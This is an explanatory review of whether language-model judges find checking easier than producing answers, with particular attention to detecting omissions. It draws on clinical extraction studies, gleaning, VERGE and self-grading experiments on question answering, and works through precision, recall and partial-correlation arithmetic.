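# Is checking easier than producing? When language-model judges can find what an answer leaves out

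## What the assumption says and why LLM judges rest on it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, compare or find faults in outputs, usually those of another model. An output might be a summary of a news story, a clinical note drafted from a recorded consultation, or an answer to an exam question. Developers use LLM judges to rank models and to keep bad output from reaching readers. This practice rests on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

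In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the judging procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the thing to evaluate, C is the surrounding prompt, ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is the verdict. They sort the prompts into four forms, which ask the model to give a score (from 1 to 10, say), answer yes or no, pick the better of two outputs, or choose from several options.

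LLM judges are appealing mostly because they cost less than human experts, who give the fullest assessments but are scarce. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, count the words that an output shares with a human-written text, so they are inexpensive but often miss the meaning. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) notes that fixed test rules do no better with free-form text. An LLM judge can return a verdict on any text in seconds.

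None of this is a reason to believe the judge's verdict. If a model made mistakes when it wrote a summary, why would a similar model do better at marking it? Athina AI, which sells tools for evaluating LLM applications, raises this question in its documentation and answers, "Classification (pass/fail) is usually a much easier task than your generation". Its reasoning is that an application may have to meet many conditions and write a long reply, while the judge gets one narrow question, such as whether a passage contains the answer to a query. The page offers no measurements, so it is only an example of the claim, not evidence for it. It also advises running the same grading prompt several times and discarding results that change, which can reveal an inconsistent judge but not one that misses the same thing every time.

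Researchers start from the same premise. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), one model wrote a hundred candidate solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, chose among them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) assumes that verifying a solution is often easier than writing one from scratch. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) justifies its use of a judge by citing an earlier finding that models are often better at giving comparative feedback than at solving problems.

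The generation-verification gap is the usual name for the difference between how well a model judges outputs and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) points out that the name covers at least three separate phenomena. The factual gap is between recognising and recalling. A model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?", plausibly because the first means choosing between two words and the second means choosing from a whole vocabulary. The computational gap appears in problems whose solutions are slow to find and quick to check. The aesthetic gap appears when a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. There is no obvious reason why evidence for one of these should apply to the others, and none of them is about noticing that something is missing.

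### What P versus NP does and does not support

Much of the intuition comes from the computational kind, and so from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate, which is evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

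A standard example is deciding whether a partly filled Sudoku grid, which can be any size, has a solution. A completed grid is the certificate, and checking it takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. Nobody knows a method that finds such a grid in polynomial time for every puzzle. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses a more dramatic example from cryptography. If someone is given the product of two 1000-digit primes, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook then applies the point to generative AI, whose unreliability would matter less wherever checking is that easy.

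Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different classes, but no one has proved it. Davidson and colleagues call generation "provably harder" for many problems, which goes beyond what has been proved while P versus NP is open. Even if P and NP do differ, that supports less than people tend to conclude from it, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The definition also requires a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof, in general, that a large grid has none. The familiar examples all involve showing that something exists, which is a different task from showing that nothing else exists.

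Some of the literature on language models applies the theory loosely. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that verifying is easier for an LLM than generating because most people believe P ≠ NP and LLMs are aligned with most people. But P ≠ NP is a conjecture about worst-case running times, and it doesn't show whether a particular model will notice a particular mistake. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a better argument. It treats a chain of reasoning as a path through a graph from the premises to the conclusion, so generating requires finding a path, while verifying requires only testing each step of a proposed one. That seems fair for a derivation, which shows every step and so carries its own certificate, but a summary contains no comparable record of what its writer left out.

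Outside mathematics, checking is only sometimes easier than producing. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, for example, checking the final answer to a competition maths problem is trivial. The equivalent for an LLM judge is a reference answer, which is taken as correct and shown to the judge alongside the answer it has to mark. *CompassVerifier* (2025) distinguishes judging with a reference answer from judging without one, and treats the first as more straightforward. Someone still has to write the reference answer, and any omissions in it carry over to the judge's marking.

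The same claim matters in AI safety, where a central problem is how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended it in December 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. If evaluating work is easier than doing it, he argued, people can hand alignment research to AI systems and spend their own time on evaluation. His examples include formal problems, sport, consumer products, job appraisals and peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. (Agreement shows that reviewers are consistent, but not that they catch what a paper lacks.) He grants exceptions. A signature is easier to write than to authenticate, and if nobody may run a piece of code, rewriting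 it could be easier than making sure it has no hidden flaw. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that verification is not easier than generation in general, because the intuition comes from NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample was the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Critics answered that a person who delegates work need not settle hard cases and can send back anything that isn't clearly sound. That answer works well for obscure work, but less well for incomplete work, which may look clearly sound. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says the viability of delegation in general depends on whether verifying is "easy".

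### Two jobs in one word

"Checking" covers two different jobs, which a small example can separate. Suppose a model reads a two-page patient record and lists the medicines the patient takes. The record is the source, meaning the text the model's output is based on. The patient takes ten medicines. Seven are in a table on the first page, and the other three are in running text on the second: a tablet that a cardiologist started, eye drops in a nurse's remark, and an inhaler under its brand name. The model's list has eight entries, the seven from the table plus penicillin, which the record mentions only as an allergy.

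To confirm that metformin belongs on the list, a checker looks for the word and stops after finding a line that supports it. That line is enough only if no later line cancels it, since a doctor may start a medicine on page one and end it on page two. Rejecting a false entry can take longer. If the model invented the medicine, no line mentions it and the checker may have to scan both pages, but the checker still knows what to look for.

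Checking that the list is complete is harder, because no single line of the record can confirm it. The checker has to read the whole record and decide whether each line names a medicine missing from the list, which amounts to repeating the extraction. This need not take more work than the original task, because the checker can always redo the extraction and compare the two lists. But checking is then no longer easier than producing the list, and it is only as reliable as the second extraction. If the first model missed the eye drops because they were mentioned in passing, the second may well miss them for the same reason.

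The argument from simplicity goes wrong here because the length of an answer is a poor guide to the work needed to reach it. "Is metformin in the record?" and "Is this list complete?" both have one-word answers, but they can take different amounts of work.

An omission is information that should be in the output but is missing, like the tablet, the eye drops and the inhaler. A commission is information in the output that is false, altered or unsupported by the source, like the penicillin. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that a reviewer can challenge a wrong inclusion because it is written in the output, whereas an omission leaves no text to challenge. They argue formally that no item-by-item review can rule out omissions.

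An omission is easy to check once somebody names it. Answering "Is the inhaler on the list?" takes only a glance. Two of the sample prompts that Gu and colleagues reproduce illustrate this. In one, the judge gets an article and a sentence and must decide whether the article supports the sentence, which tests for commission. In the other, the judge gets a summary and a numbered list of content units and must decide which units follow from the summary. This tests for omission, and it works only because someone has already gone through the source and listed the units.

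A single judge often does both jobs at once. *EmbGen* (2026) has GPT-5 rate answers for factual accuracy, meaning that their claims agree with a reference answer, and for completeness, meaning that they cover every required element of the question. It then derives one right-or-wrong label that is strict about facts but tolerates minor omissions. This label is reasonable for many purposes, but a high score on it does not show how often answers left out something small.

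### The measures

Precision is the share of items in the output that are correct. Seven of the eight entries on the medicine list are right, so its precision is 7/8, or 0.875. Recall is the share of items that should be in the output that actually appear there. The list includes seven of the ten medicines in the record, so its recall is 7/10, or 0.70. Calculating precision requires only the list and the source. Calculating recall, which measures omissions, also requires the total of ten, so somebody must first find every medicine in the record.

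F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For lists, it equals twice the number of correct entries divided by the combined length of the list and the true list, here 2 × 7 / (8 + 10), or about 0.78. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower one than their ordinary average is. For example, a list whose only entry is correct would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average is 0.55, and F1 is about 0.18.

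If a judge checks the original list entry by entry and removes the penicillin, precision rises to 1 and F1 to 0.82, but recall stays at 0.70. A judge that only removes entries can never raise recall, however good it is. When an entry is altered, such as metformin listed at the wrong dose, strict matching counts both a commission and an omission, because the wrong entry is present and the right one is missing.

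Those measures describe the list, while measures of the judge need many lists. Suppose a judge reads 100 medicine lists, of which 40 are faultless and 60 lack something. If it flags 10 of the 40 faultless lists, its false-alarm rate is 25%. This rate matters because a judge could catch every omission by flagging every list. Plain accuracy can also mislead. Davidson and colleagues point out that a useful verifier has to do better than always guessing the more likely verdict. If nine lists in ten are faultless, a judge that passes every list is right 90% of the time without finding a single omission.

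Many judges give a score instead of a flag, and the usual measure for them is AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the judge ranks a random faulty output as worse than a random sound one, with ties counting half. If two faulty lists score 4 and 7 out of 10, and three sound lists score 6, 8 and 9, there are six ways to pair a faulty list with a sound one. The faulty list has the lower score in five of them (the exception is 7 against 6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, or 50% in papers that use percentages, as *Circe* (2026) does in its tests of methods by which models evaluate their own answers. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the pass mark. A judge that gives every sound list 9 and every faulty list 8 has a perfect AUC of 1, but with a pass mark of 7 it passes the faulty lists too.

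## A model checking its own extraction from clinical records

In *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, Gero, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) gave language models a task much like the one in the imaginary record with the ten medicines. A model pulled medicines, diagnoses and other items out of medical text, then checked its own list. The researchers call this self-verification and write that it is possible because verification is often much easier than generation.

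The models in that experiment are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate what a current model can extract. The experiment is still useful because Gero and colleagues also ran parts of the check separately, so we can see where the improvement came from.

### Four steps

Each step is a separate call to the same model with a different prompt. In the extraction step, the model reads the text and writes a bulleted list. In the omission step, it looks for anything missing from the list. In the evidence step, it quotes a passage from the text to support each item, and in the prune step, it uses those quotes to remove incorrect items.

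The paper illustrates this with a patient who has hypertension and a mass on the right adrenal gland. The extraction step finds only hypertension. The omission step adds the adrenal mass, but also liver fibrosis, which the patient does not have. The model then looks for supporting quotes. The quote for liver fibrosis shows that doctors had ruled it out, so the prune step deletes the condition.

A single omission step may not be enough for a long document. For tasks whose texts averaged more than 2,000 characters, Gero and colleagues repeated the step five times and carried on until the model found nothing new.

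The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the first, the model named the arms (the groups that receive different treatments) of the clinical trials described in 100 abstracts, with about two arms per trial. In the second, it listed the medicines in 105 snippets of clinical notes, averaging 382 characters, and marked each medicine as active, discontinued or neither. In the third and hardest, it assigned ICD codes, the standard codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures, to hospital records from two databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The MIMIC-IV discharge summaries averaged 1,400 words. ICD codes do not appear in the text, so the model first extracted diagnoses and then converted each to a code. Only the 50 most common codes counted.

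The models were GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and an early GPT-4. An item counted as correct only if it matched the annotators' wording exactly, ignoring capitalization, so a model that abbreviated a full name lost both precision and recall. The published scores are macro averages, meaning they average separately calculated scores instead of pooling all the items into one count.

Self-verification raised F1 for every model on every task in the main results, by 0.004 to 0.114. The average gain is given as 0.056 in the text, but the gains across the fifteen pairs of scores in the table average about 0.035. The difference may come from a gain of more than 0.3 for GPT-4 on medication status, which appears in the text but not in the table.

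### What each step contributed

Gero and colleagues separated the effects of the steps with an ablation, an experiment that compares a full system with versions lacking some of its parts. They ran it for medicine names with GPT-3.5 and for the ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV with GPT-4.

| Task | Steps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine names | Extraction only | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
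| Medicine names | With omission step | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.913 |
| Medicine names | With prune step | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
| Medicine names | Full pipeline | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| ICD-10 codes | Extraction only | 0.544 | 0.448 | 0.487 |
| ICD-10 codes | With omission step | 0.553 | 0.501 | 0.517 |
| ICD-10 codes | With prune step | 0.557 | 0.451 | 0.504 |
| ICD-10 codes | Full pipeline | 0.558 | 0.498 | 0.533 |

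For medicine names, the omission step raised recall from 0.928 to 0.946 and lowered precision from 0.929 to 0.881. By the end of the full pipeline, recall had returned to 0.928.

Suppose the texts mention 1,000 medicines and the scores came from one pooled list. (They are macro averages, so the counts are only illustrative.) The first extraction finds 928 of the medicines and adds about 71 false ones. After the omission step, the list has 946 true medicines and about 128 false ones. The step added 18 true medicines and 57 false ones, so only about a quarter of the additions were right. The full pipeline ends with 928 true medicines, the same number as the first extraction, and 57 false ones, about 14 fewer.

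The omission step helped somewhat in that pipeline. Pruning alone cut the number of true medicines from 928 to 916, and the extra search for omissions roughly made up for that loss.

The ICD-10 results are quite different. Per 1,000 true codes, the first extraction finds 448, and the omission step adds 53 true codes and about 29 false ones. Pruning then removes only 3 of the true codes, leaving recall at 0.498. (With pruning alone, recall rises from 0.448 to 0.451. Deleting codes cannot find new ones, so this is presumably variation between runs.) Gero and colleagues note that the omission step seems to matter more for long inputs, probably because the model can find evidence it missed on a single reading.

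That explanation is plausible. The first extraction missed only 72 of every 1,000 medicines but 552 of every 1,000 codes, so a second search of the discharge summaries had much more to find. Yet at least five rounds of searching recovered only about a tenth of the missing codes. The rounds ended when the model reported no more omissions, with about half the correct codes still missing. Some of that shortfall has other causes. The model may have found a diagnosis but assigned it the wrong code, and the hospital's coders may have relied on documents other than the discharge summary. Even so, the model's report of no further omissions was clearly poor evidence that the list was complete.

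### A second extraction and a check

The results make more sense if the omission step is counted as a second extraction rather than as verification. Gero and colleagues reproduce a version of the prompt with the instruction "Find any medications in the patient note that were missed." As with the imaginary record, following this instruction means repeating the extraction, except that the model now has a list of medicines it need not report again. The omission step therefore has the same kinds of errors as any extraction, with some items overlooked and others invented.

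The prune step is a real check, because the model is given an item and a quote and must decide whether the quote supports the item. Verification could well be easier than generation here. Pruning raised precision on both tasks, though it lowered recall on the medicine lists.

Someone could object that the omission step still counts as checking because the model works from an existing list. To test this, one could run the plain extraction prompt again, merge the results and see whether recall rises by the same amount. The ablation doesn't include this comparison, so it can't show whether asking for omissions adds anything beyond repeating the extraction.

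One result suggests that the extra reading matters more than the instruction to check. Gero and colleagues also tried putting all the steps into a single prompt, which told the model to look for missed items, find evidence and verify each item before answering. This did worse than plain extraction in five of six comparisons and nearly tied in the sixth. ChatGPT's F1 on medicine names fell from 0.892 to 0.758. This is only weak evidence, because a long prompt can hurt performance for other reasons, but telling the model to check for omissions evidently could not replace a separate pass through the text.

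The quotes from the evidence step also let a person audit the list quickly. For clinical trials, 93% of GPT-4's quotes overlapped with passages that human annotators had marked as describing treatments. But only items on the list can have quotes. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) warns that clinical AI tools have no equivalent safeguard for missed facts, so these are likely to go undetected.

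### Gleaning, or asking again

GraphRAG, a Microsoft system for answering questions about large collections of documents, uses repeated extraction more openly. A model turns the documents into a knowledge graph, a network of entities (such as people, places and organisations) and the relationships between them. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, found that a model tends to extract few entities from long passages. In one sample, GPT-4 extracted almost twice as many entity references when the text was split into pieces of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than 2,400. Shorter pieces require the model to run more often.

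The remedy is a procedure called gleaning. The program gives the model its own list of entities and asks whether it extracted all of them, using a setting that forces a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is no, the program adds the sentence "MANY entities were missed in the last extraction" and the model extracts again. This can repeat up to a fixed number of rounds.

Gleaning separates two steps that Gero and colleagues combine in their omission step. The first is a check, in the form of an open question (one that names no particular item to look for), and it only determines whether to extract again. The second is another extraction, which finds any missing entities. Edge and colleagues don't report how often the model's yes or no was right. The sentence about "MANY" missed entities is the same whether the model overlooked one or fifty, so it encourages the model to keep looking but doesn't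 indicate what is missing.

They measured how many entity references the model detected, and concluded that gleaning allows longer pieces of text without a drop in quality or the forced introduction of noise. A count can't establish that, because it includes false entries as well as correct ones. In the worked example, the omission step added about 75 entries to the medicine list, and 57 of those were false.

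A more recent test has the same problem. Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, added one gleaning pass to a system that builds knowledge graphs, using Llama-3.3-70B on a small set of Wikipedia text. Relationships rose from 321 to 450 and entities from 403 to 447. Rajah describes this as a gain in recall but did not test whether the additional relationships were correct. The result also comes from a single run, and gleaning was not the only change, because the new version also merged different names for one entity, such as "Babbage" and "Charles Babbage".

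Repeating an extraction is a reasonable way to raise recall, particularly on long texts, and splitting the text into shorter pieces may give some of the same improvement. Each extra pass also adds false items. Anyone using this method needs to check the additions separately and measure both precision and recall against a human-made list, because a longer output could be better or worse.

### Extraction systems from 2025 and 2026

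Newer models still tend to miss more than they invent. In *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, all four models tested had lower recall than precision when extracting medical terms. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 76% precision and 70% recall under strict matching. The gap can be far wider when the items are less clear-cut. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a model extracting information from ten sources for a literature review had precision above 90% and recall below 25%. Such misses also matter when an extracted list is later used as the standard for judging something else, as with the fact lists for clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

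Despite this, several systems use verification only to choose among items that an earlier step produced. In *Prompt Framework for Extracting Scale-Related Knowledge Entities from Chinese Medical Literature*, the model answers "Yes" or "No" for each term it extracted, and a "No" deletes the term. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) treats ICD code verification as a multiple-choice question about a set of candidates. *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retrieves candidates from more than 70,000 codes, and a model then rates each one as supported, possible or not supported by the patient's note. This makes verification manageable, since no model could consider 70,000 codes one by one. But the model cannot approve a code that the search missed, except for some combination codes that the system derives from codes it has already retrieved.

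Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, tried to check for both kinds of error. Their system searches clinical notes of adults under 50 for six warning signs of colorectal cancer, such as rectal bleeding and weight loss, and for a family history of the disease. It has to answer yes or no for each of the seven. Each is a closed check, a question about one named fact, which should be easier to answer than whether anything is missing.

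When the answer is yes, a verifier checks that the supporting quote is in the note and is about that symptom. When the answer is no, it searches the note for signs of the symptom. If either check finds a problem, the model reconsiders its answer, for up to five rounds. Hooman and colleagues measured the effect on 4,033 combinations of note and finding that a clinician had labelled. Precision rose from 0.764 to 0.849, while recall went from 0.705 to 0.702, a difference well within the range expected by chance. Those rates imply that the system made about 65 fewer false claims and found two fewer true symptoms.

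The verifier did check the negative answers. Of the 367 answers it sent back, it flagged 189 for evidence the model might have missed. Either most of these flags were wrong or the model failed to act on them when it reconsidered, and the few symptoms it recovered were offset by others it lost. Hooman and colleagues acknowledge that their main check targets unsupported positive answers and that the search for missed symptoms is narrower.

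They then targeted the misses more directly by reviewing 571 negative answers where the model had been close to undecided. Only 53 of these were wrong. The review corrected 5 of the 53 and introduced 35 new false positives, so recall rose to only 0.709 and precision dropped to 0.802. In the other 48 cases, the model had the right note and the symptom's name but still missed the symptom. A closed check specifies what to look for, but it doesn't help a model that misreads the relevant passage. For example, some of these notes described a symptom early on and later reported that it had gone away.

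Changing the extraction prompt had a larger effect on recall. Clinical notes often contain a templated checklist that marks every symptom as absent by default, even when the doctor's account describes one. In an early version of the system, telling the model to trust the doctor's account over the checklist raised recall from 0.715 to 0.755 but lowered precision from 0.706 to 0.625.

These results may not generalise far. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and dates from 2024, and the labels came from one clinician. The same pattern appeared with Ministral 3, a newer model with 14 billion parameters, which had a precision of 0.861 and a recall of 0.693 on the verification step. A much stronger model might still recover more of the misses.

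*An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used better models, and recall did improve. The texts were abstracts of medical papers, not patient records. DeepSeek V3.2-Exp extracted statements in three parts, such as a habit, a disease and the relation between them, and GPT-5.2-Thinking checked and corrected them. The checker was therefore judging another model's work, which may itself have made a difference. On 200 abstracts with 619 correct statements, precision rose from 88.2% to 91.1% and recall from 90.0% to 92.9%.

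The check raised recall by correcting statements the model had already extracted, so this result does not contradict the others. The number of extracted statements was 631 both before and after. The checker flagged 43 statements, of which 32 were wrong, and revision corrected 29 of those. The other 11 had been right, and revision made all of them wrong. The net gain of 18 correct statements accounts for the whole rise in recall. A statement with the wrong relation, like metformin listed at the wrong dose, counts against both precision and recall, so correcting it improves both.

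The gain is real, but it came from correcting errors that were visible in the first model's output. To catch statements that the first model had missed entirely, the system only flagged outputs with fewer than three statements, which is a crude safeguard. After verification, 44 of the 619 correct statements were still missing.

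## Models grading answers to questions they can also answer

When checking an extracted list partly means extracting it again, it is hard to tell how well the model checks. Question answering allows a more direct test, in which a model answers a question and, in a separate prompt, grades an answer to the same question. Researchers mark both the answer and the grade against a known correct answer. Most of the answers are a name, a number or a short phrase, so little can be left out. These experiments therefore test whether a model can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, which is where checking is most likely to be easier than producing. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model can notice omissions.

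### Grading with and without a passage

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) hypothesizes that models understand less than people who can write equally well. It measures understanding by having a model pick the right answer from a set or answer questions about a text the model has written. Because the hypothesis compares models with people, a model could fit it and still be better at picking answers than at writing them, as long as the gap is larger for people who write equally well.

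*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models on both answering questions and evaluating answers, using TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The models did worse at evaluating than at answering. Oh and colleagues also found cases of what they call unfaithful evaluation, where a model graded answers accurately in an area it knew little about. If checking is easier than answering, we would expect such cases, just as people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. Some could also be luck, because random guessing gets half of right-or-wrong verdicts correct on average.

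When a model misjudges an answer to a trivia question, it may have judged poorly, or it may never have learned the fact. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) removed this ambiguity by giving the model a passage as its only source of information. The model answered a question about the passage and then judged its own answer.

The experiment used two models and four sets of questions. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about short Wikipedia passages, including some whose answers aren't in the passage. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic with details from the text. HotpotQA and MuSiQue require multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts from different places, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. On every set except MuSiQue, the models were more accurate at answering than at evaluating their own answers.

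Bandyopadhyay looked for the cause in the models' attention, the mechanism that weights each earlier piece of text as the model produces the next one. When evaluating, the models gave the passage between a third and a fifth of the attention they gave it when answering, and they gave very little to the answer itself. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what influenced an output, but this pattern would explain the result. A model has to use the passage to answer "Which year did the bridge open?", but it can produce the word "correct" without using the passage at all. A judge that gives the passage so little attention would presumably be even worse at noticing what an answer left out.

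Another possible cause is training, since models get far more practice at answering than at grading. Bandyopadhyay tested this using LoRA, a way of training a model further by adjusting a small set of added weights. Extra training on answering made the models accept too many answers, and extra training on grading made them worse at answering. Bandyopadhyay concludes that the asymmetry is not an artefact of training. The results show fairly clearly that practice at one task doesn't carry over to the other, but this is a weaker claim, because different or longer training might still produce a judge that outperforms the answerer.

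### Putting answering and grading on one scale

Saying that a model is "more accurate" at answering than at grading sounds simple, but the two percentages measure different things. Suppose a model answers a share g of the questions correctly. When it grades its own answers, it accepts a share a of the right ones and rejects a share r of the wrong ones. Its accuracy as a judge, s, is then

s = g × a + (1 − g) × r

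A judge that accepts every answer has a = 1 and r = 0, so s = g. A model that approves all its own answers is therefore exactly as accurate at grading as at answering, even though it has checked nothing. Davidson and colleagues define the generation-verification gap for self-grading as s − g, which is above zero only when the judge catches more wrong answers than it rejects right ones. In Bandyopadhyay's results, the judges would have graded more accurately on three of the four question sets by approving everything.

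The formula also shows that the outcome depends on how hard the questions are. The next table shows a hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones in each of four sets of 100 questions.

| Questions answered correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts | Difference from answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 81 | 4 | 85 | −5 |
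| 80 | 72 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 | 54 | 16 | 70 | +10 |
| 40 | 36 | 24 | 60 | +20 |

The judge is equally good in every row, yet grading looks harder than answering in the top row and much easier in the bottom one. MuSiQue may have been the exception because it is probably the hardest of the four sets to answer. Its multi-hop format is a weaker explanation. Multi-hop answers may be easier to check, because a proposed answer gives the reader an end point to work back from, but HotpotQA is multi-hop too, and there the models were better at answering than at grading.

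Real judges can be much more lopsided than the imaginary one. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, 14 models evaluated model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback and caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If nine in ten pieces of feedback were correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 88.9% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. If only half were correct, it would be right 60.5% of the time, more often than the feedback itself, even though it would miss three errors in four. Such a judge would be more accurate than any writer whose accuracy was below about 86%.

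Balanced accuracy, the average of a and r, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right. A judge that approves everything always gets 50%. But balanced accuracy can't yet be compared with accuracy on open questions, because guessing yes or no is enough to get 50%, while getting 50% on open questions can take a good deal of knowledge.

Another solution is to have the model choose among several of its own answers. The result is again an answer that can be scored as right or wrong. Choosing at random would on average match the model's ordinary accuracy, so any improvement has to come from judging. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested several open and commercial models and found that they were not reliably better at discriminating among answers they had already generated than at generating answers in the first place. This method has its own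 limit, because choosing can't help when the candidates are all wrong or all right.

### Does knowing the answer help a judge?

If judging and answering draw on the same knowledge, a model should judge best on the questions it can answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this on 21 tasks, including school mathematics, multiple-choice exams in 14 subjects, and writing. Three models supplied the answers. Eleven generally stronger models reasoned step by step, then judged each answer correct or incorrect. They also answered the questions themselves. All eleven date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the exact scores are out of date.

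At first the results seem to confirm the idea. Models that answered better also tended to judge better, and each judge had a higher F1 on questions it had answered correctly. On the multiple-choice exams, for example, Llama 3.1 405B's F1 as a judge was 88.75% on the questions it got right and 32.74% on those it got wrong.

A judge that approved every answer, without using any knowledge, could show most of that difference. F1 here treats "correct" as the positive class, so this judge would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of answers that are right. Questions that a strong model gets right tend to be easy, so the weaker models will often have got them right too. Suppose, for illustration, that they were right on 80% of those questions and 20% of the others. The judge's F1 would be 0.89 on the first group and 0.33 on the second, almost the same as Llama's scores.

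Lin and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they separated the cases further. Judges did well when the answer under review was right, whether or not they had answered the question correctly themselves. They did much worse when it was wrong. Every judge called more answers correct than really were, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points across three of the datasets. The excess was small in school mathematics, at most 7 points, and reached 36 points on the writing tasks. (Writing has no single right answer, so some of that could be a difference in taste between the models and the people who supplied the labels.)

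Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when judging wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. On a multiple-choice exam, a judge could catch all of these errors by comparing the answer with its own. A model may solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next, which would account for some of the misses, but the judges were evidently not making good use of what they could work out for themselves.

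To put a number on the relationship, Lin and colleagues recorded three facts about each question: whether the judge answered it correctly (G), whether its verdict was correct (J), and whether the answer it was judging was correct (A). They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J, which removes the linear influence of A:

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²)]

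Here r(G,J) is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and likewise for the other pairs. A value of 0 means that, with A held fixed, answering correctly has no linear association with judging correctly. Eleven judges and three datasets gave 33 values, of which 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5.

So how well models answer questions gives some idea of which will judge well overall, but whether a model answers a particular question correctly is a poor guide to whether it will judge answers to that question correctly. The weak correlations may somewhat exaggerate how separate answering and judging are. On school mathematics, the best models answered and judged nearly everything correctly, and two measures that hardly vary can't correlate reliably.

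Lin and colleagues then had the judge answer the question first and put its answer in the judging prompt as the reference answer, a method they call self-reference. In one of their examples, a boy starts with 20 apples, gives away half, buys 12 and uses 5. The judge has already worked out that 17 are left, so the error is obvious when it grades an answer of 11.

Partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5. A higher correlation was almost guaranteed, because a judge that marks against its own answer will be right mostly when that answer is right. Developers want the verdicts to improve, and on the multiple-choice exams they improved only for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly. Weaker judges got worse, because a wrong reference answer leads a judge to reject correct answers. Lin and colleagues don't expect the 50% threshold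 to hold for other datasets.

Self-reference is useful, but it requires the judge to produce its own answer before grading another, so the method does not rely on checking being easier than producing.

### Where models judge better than they produce

Other studies do find that judging is easier. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested models on pragmatics, which concerns what is appropriate to say in a given context. The models acted as listeners, who judge whether something is appropriate, and as speakers, who have to say something appropriate. Across three settings, many models were substantially better listeners than speakers. As in Lin's study, performance in one role was only weakly aligned with performance in the other.

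Models may do better as listeners because a request to judge appropriateness directs their attention to it, while a speaker has to account for it along with everything else the reply must do. This gives some support to Athina AI's point about narrow questions.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does not ask small models for a verdict. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict how good an answer is. On several reasoning benchmarks, small models' activations contained strong information about answer quality even though the models wrote poor answers themselves. This supports the idea that evaluating requires less capacity than generating. However, the judge here is the model plus a classifier trained on example judgements. A small model could contain the information and still give bad verdicts when prompted.

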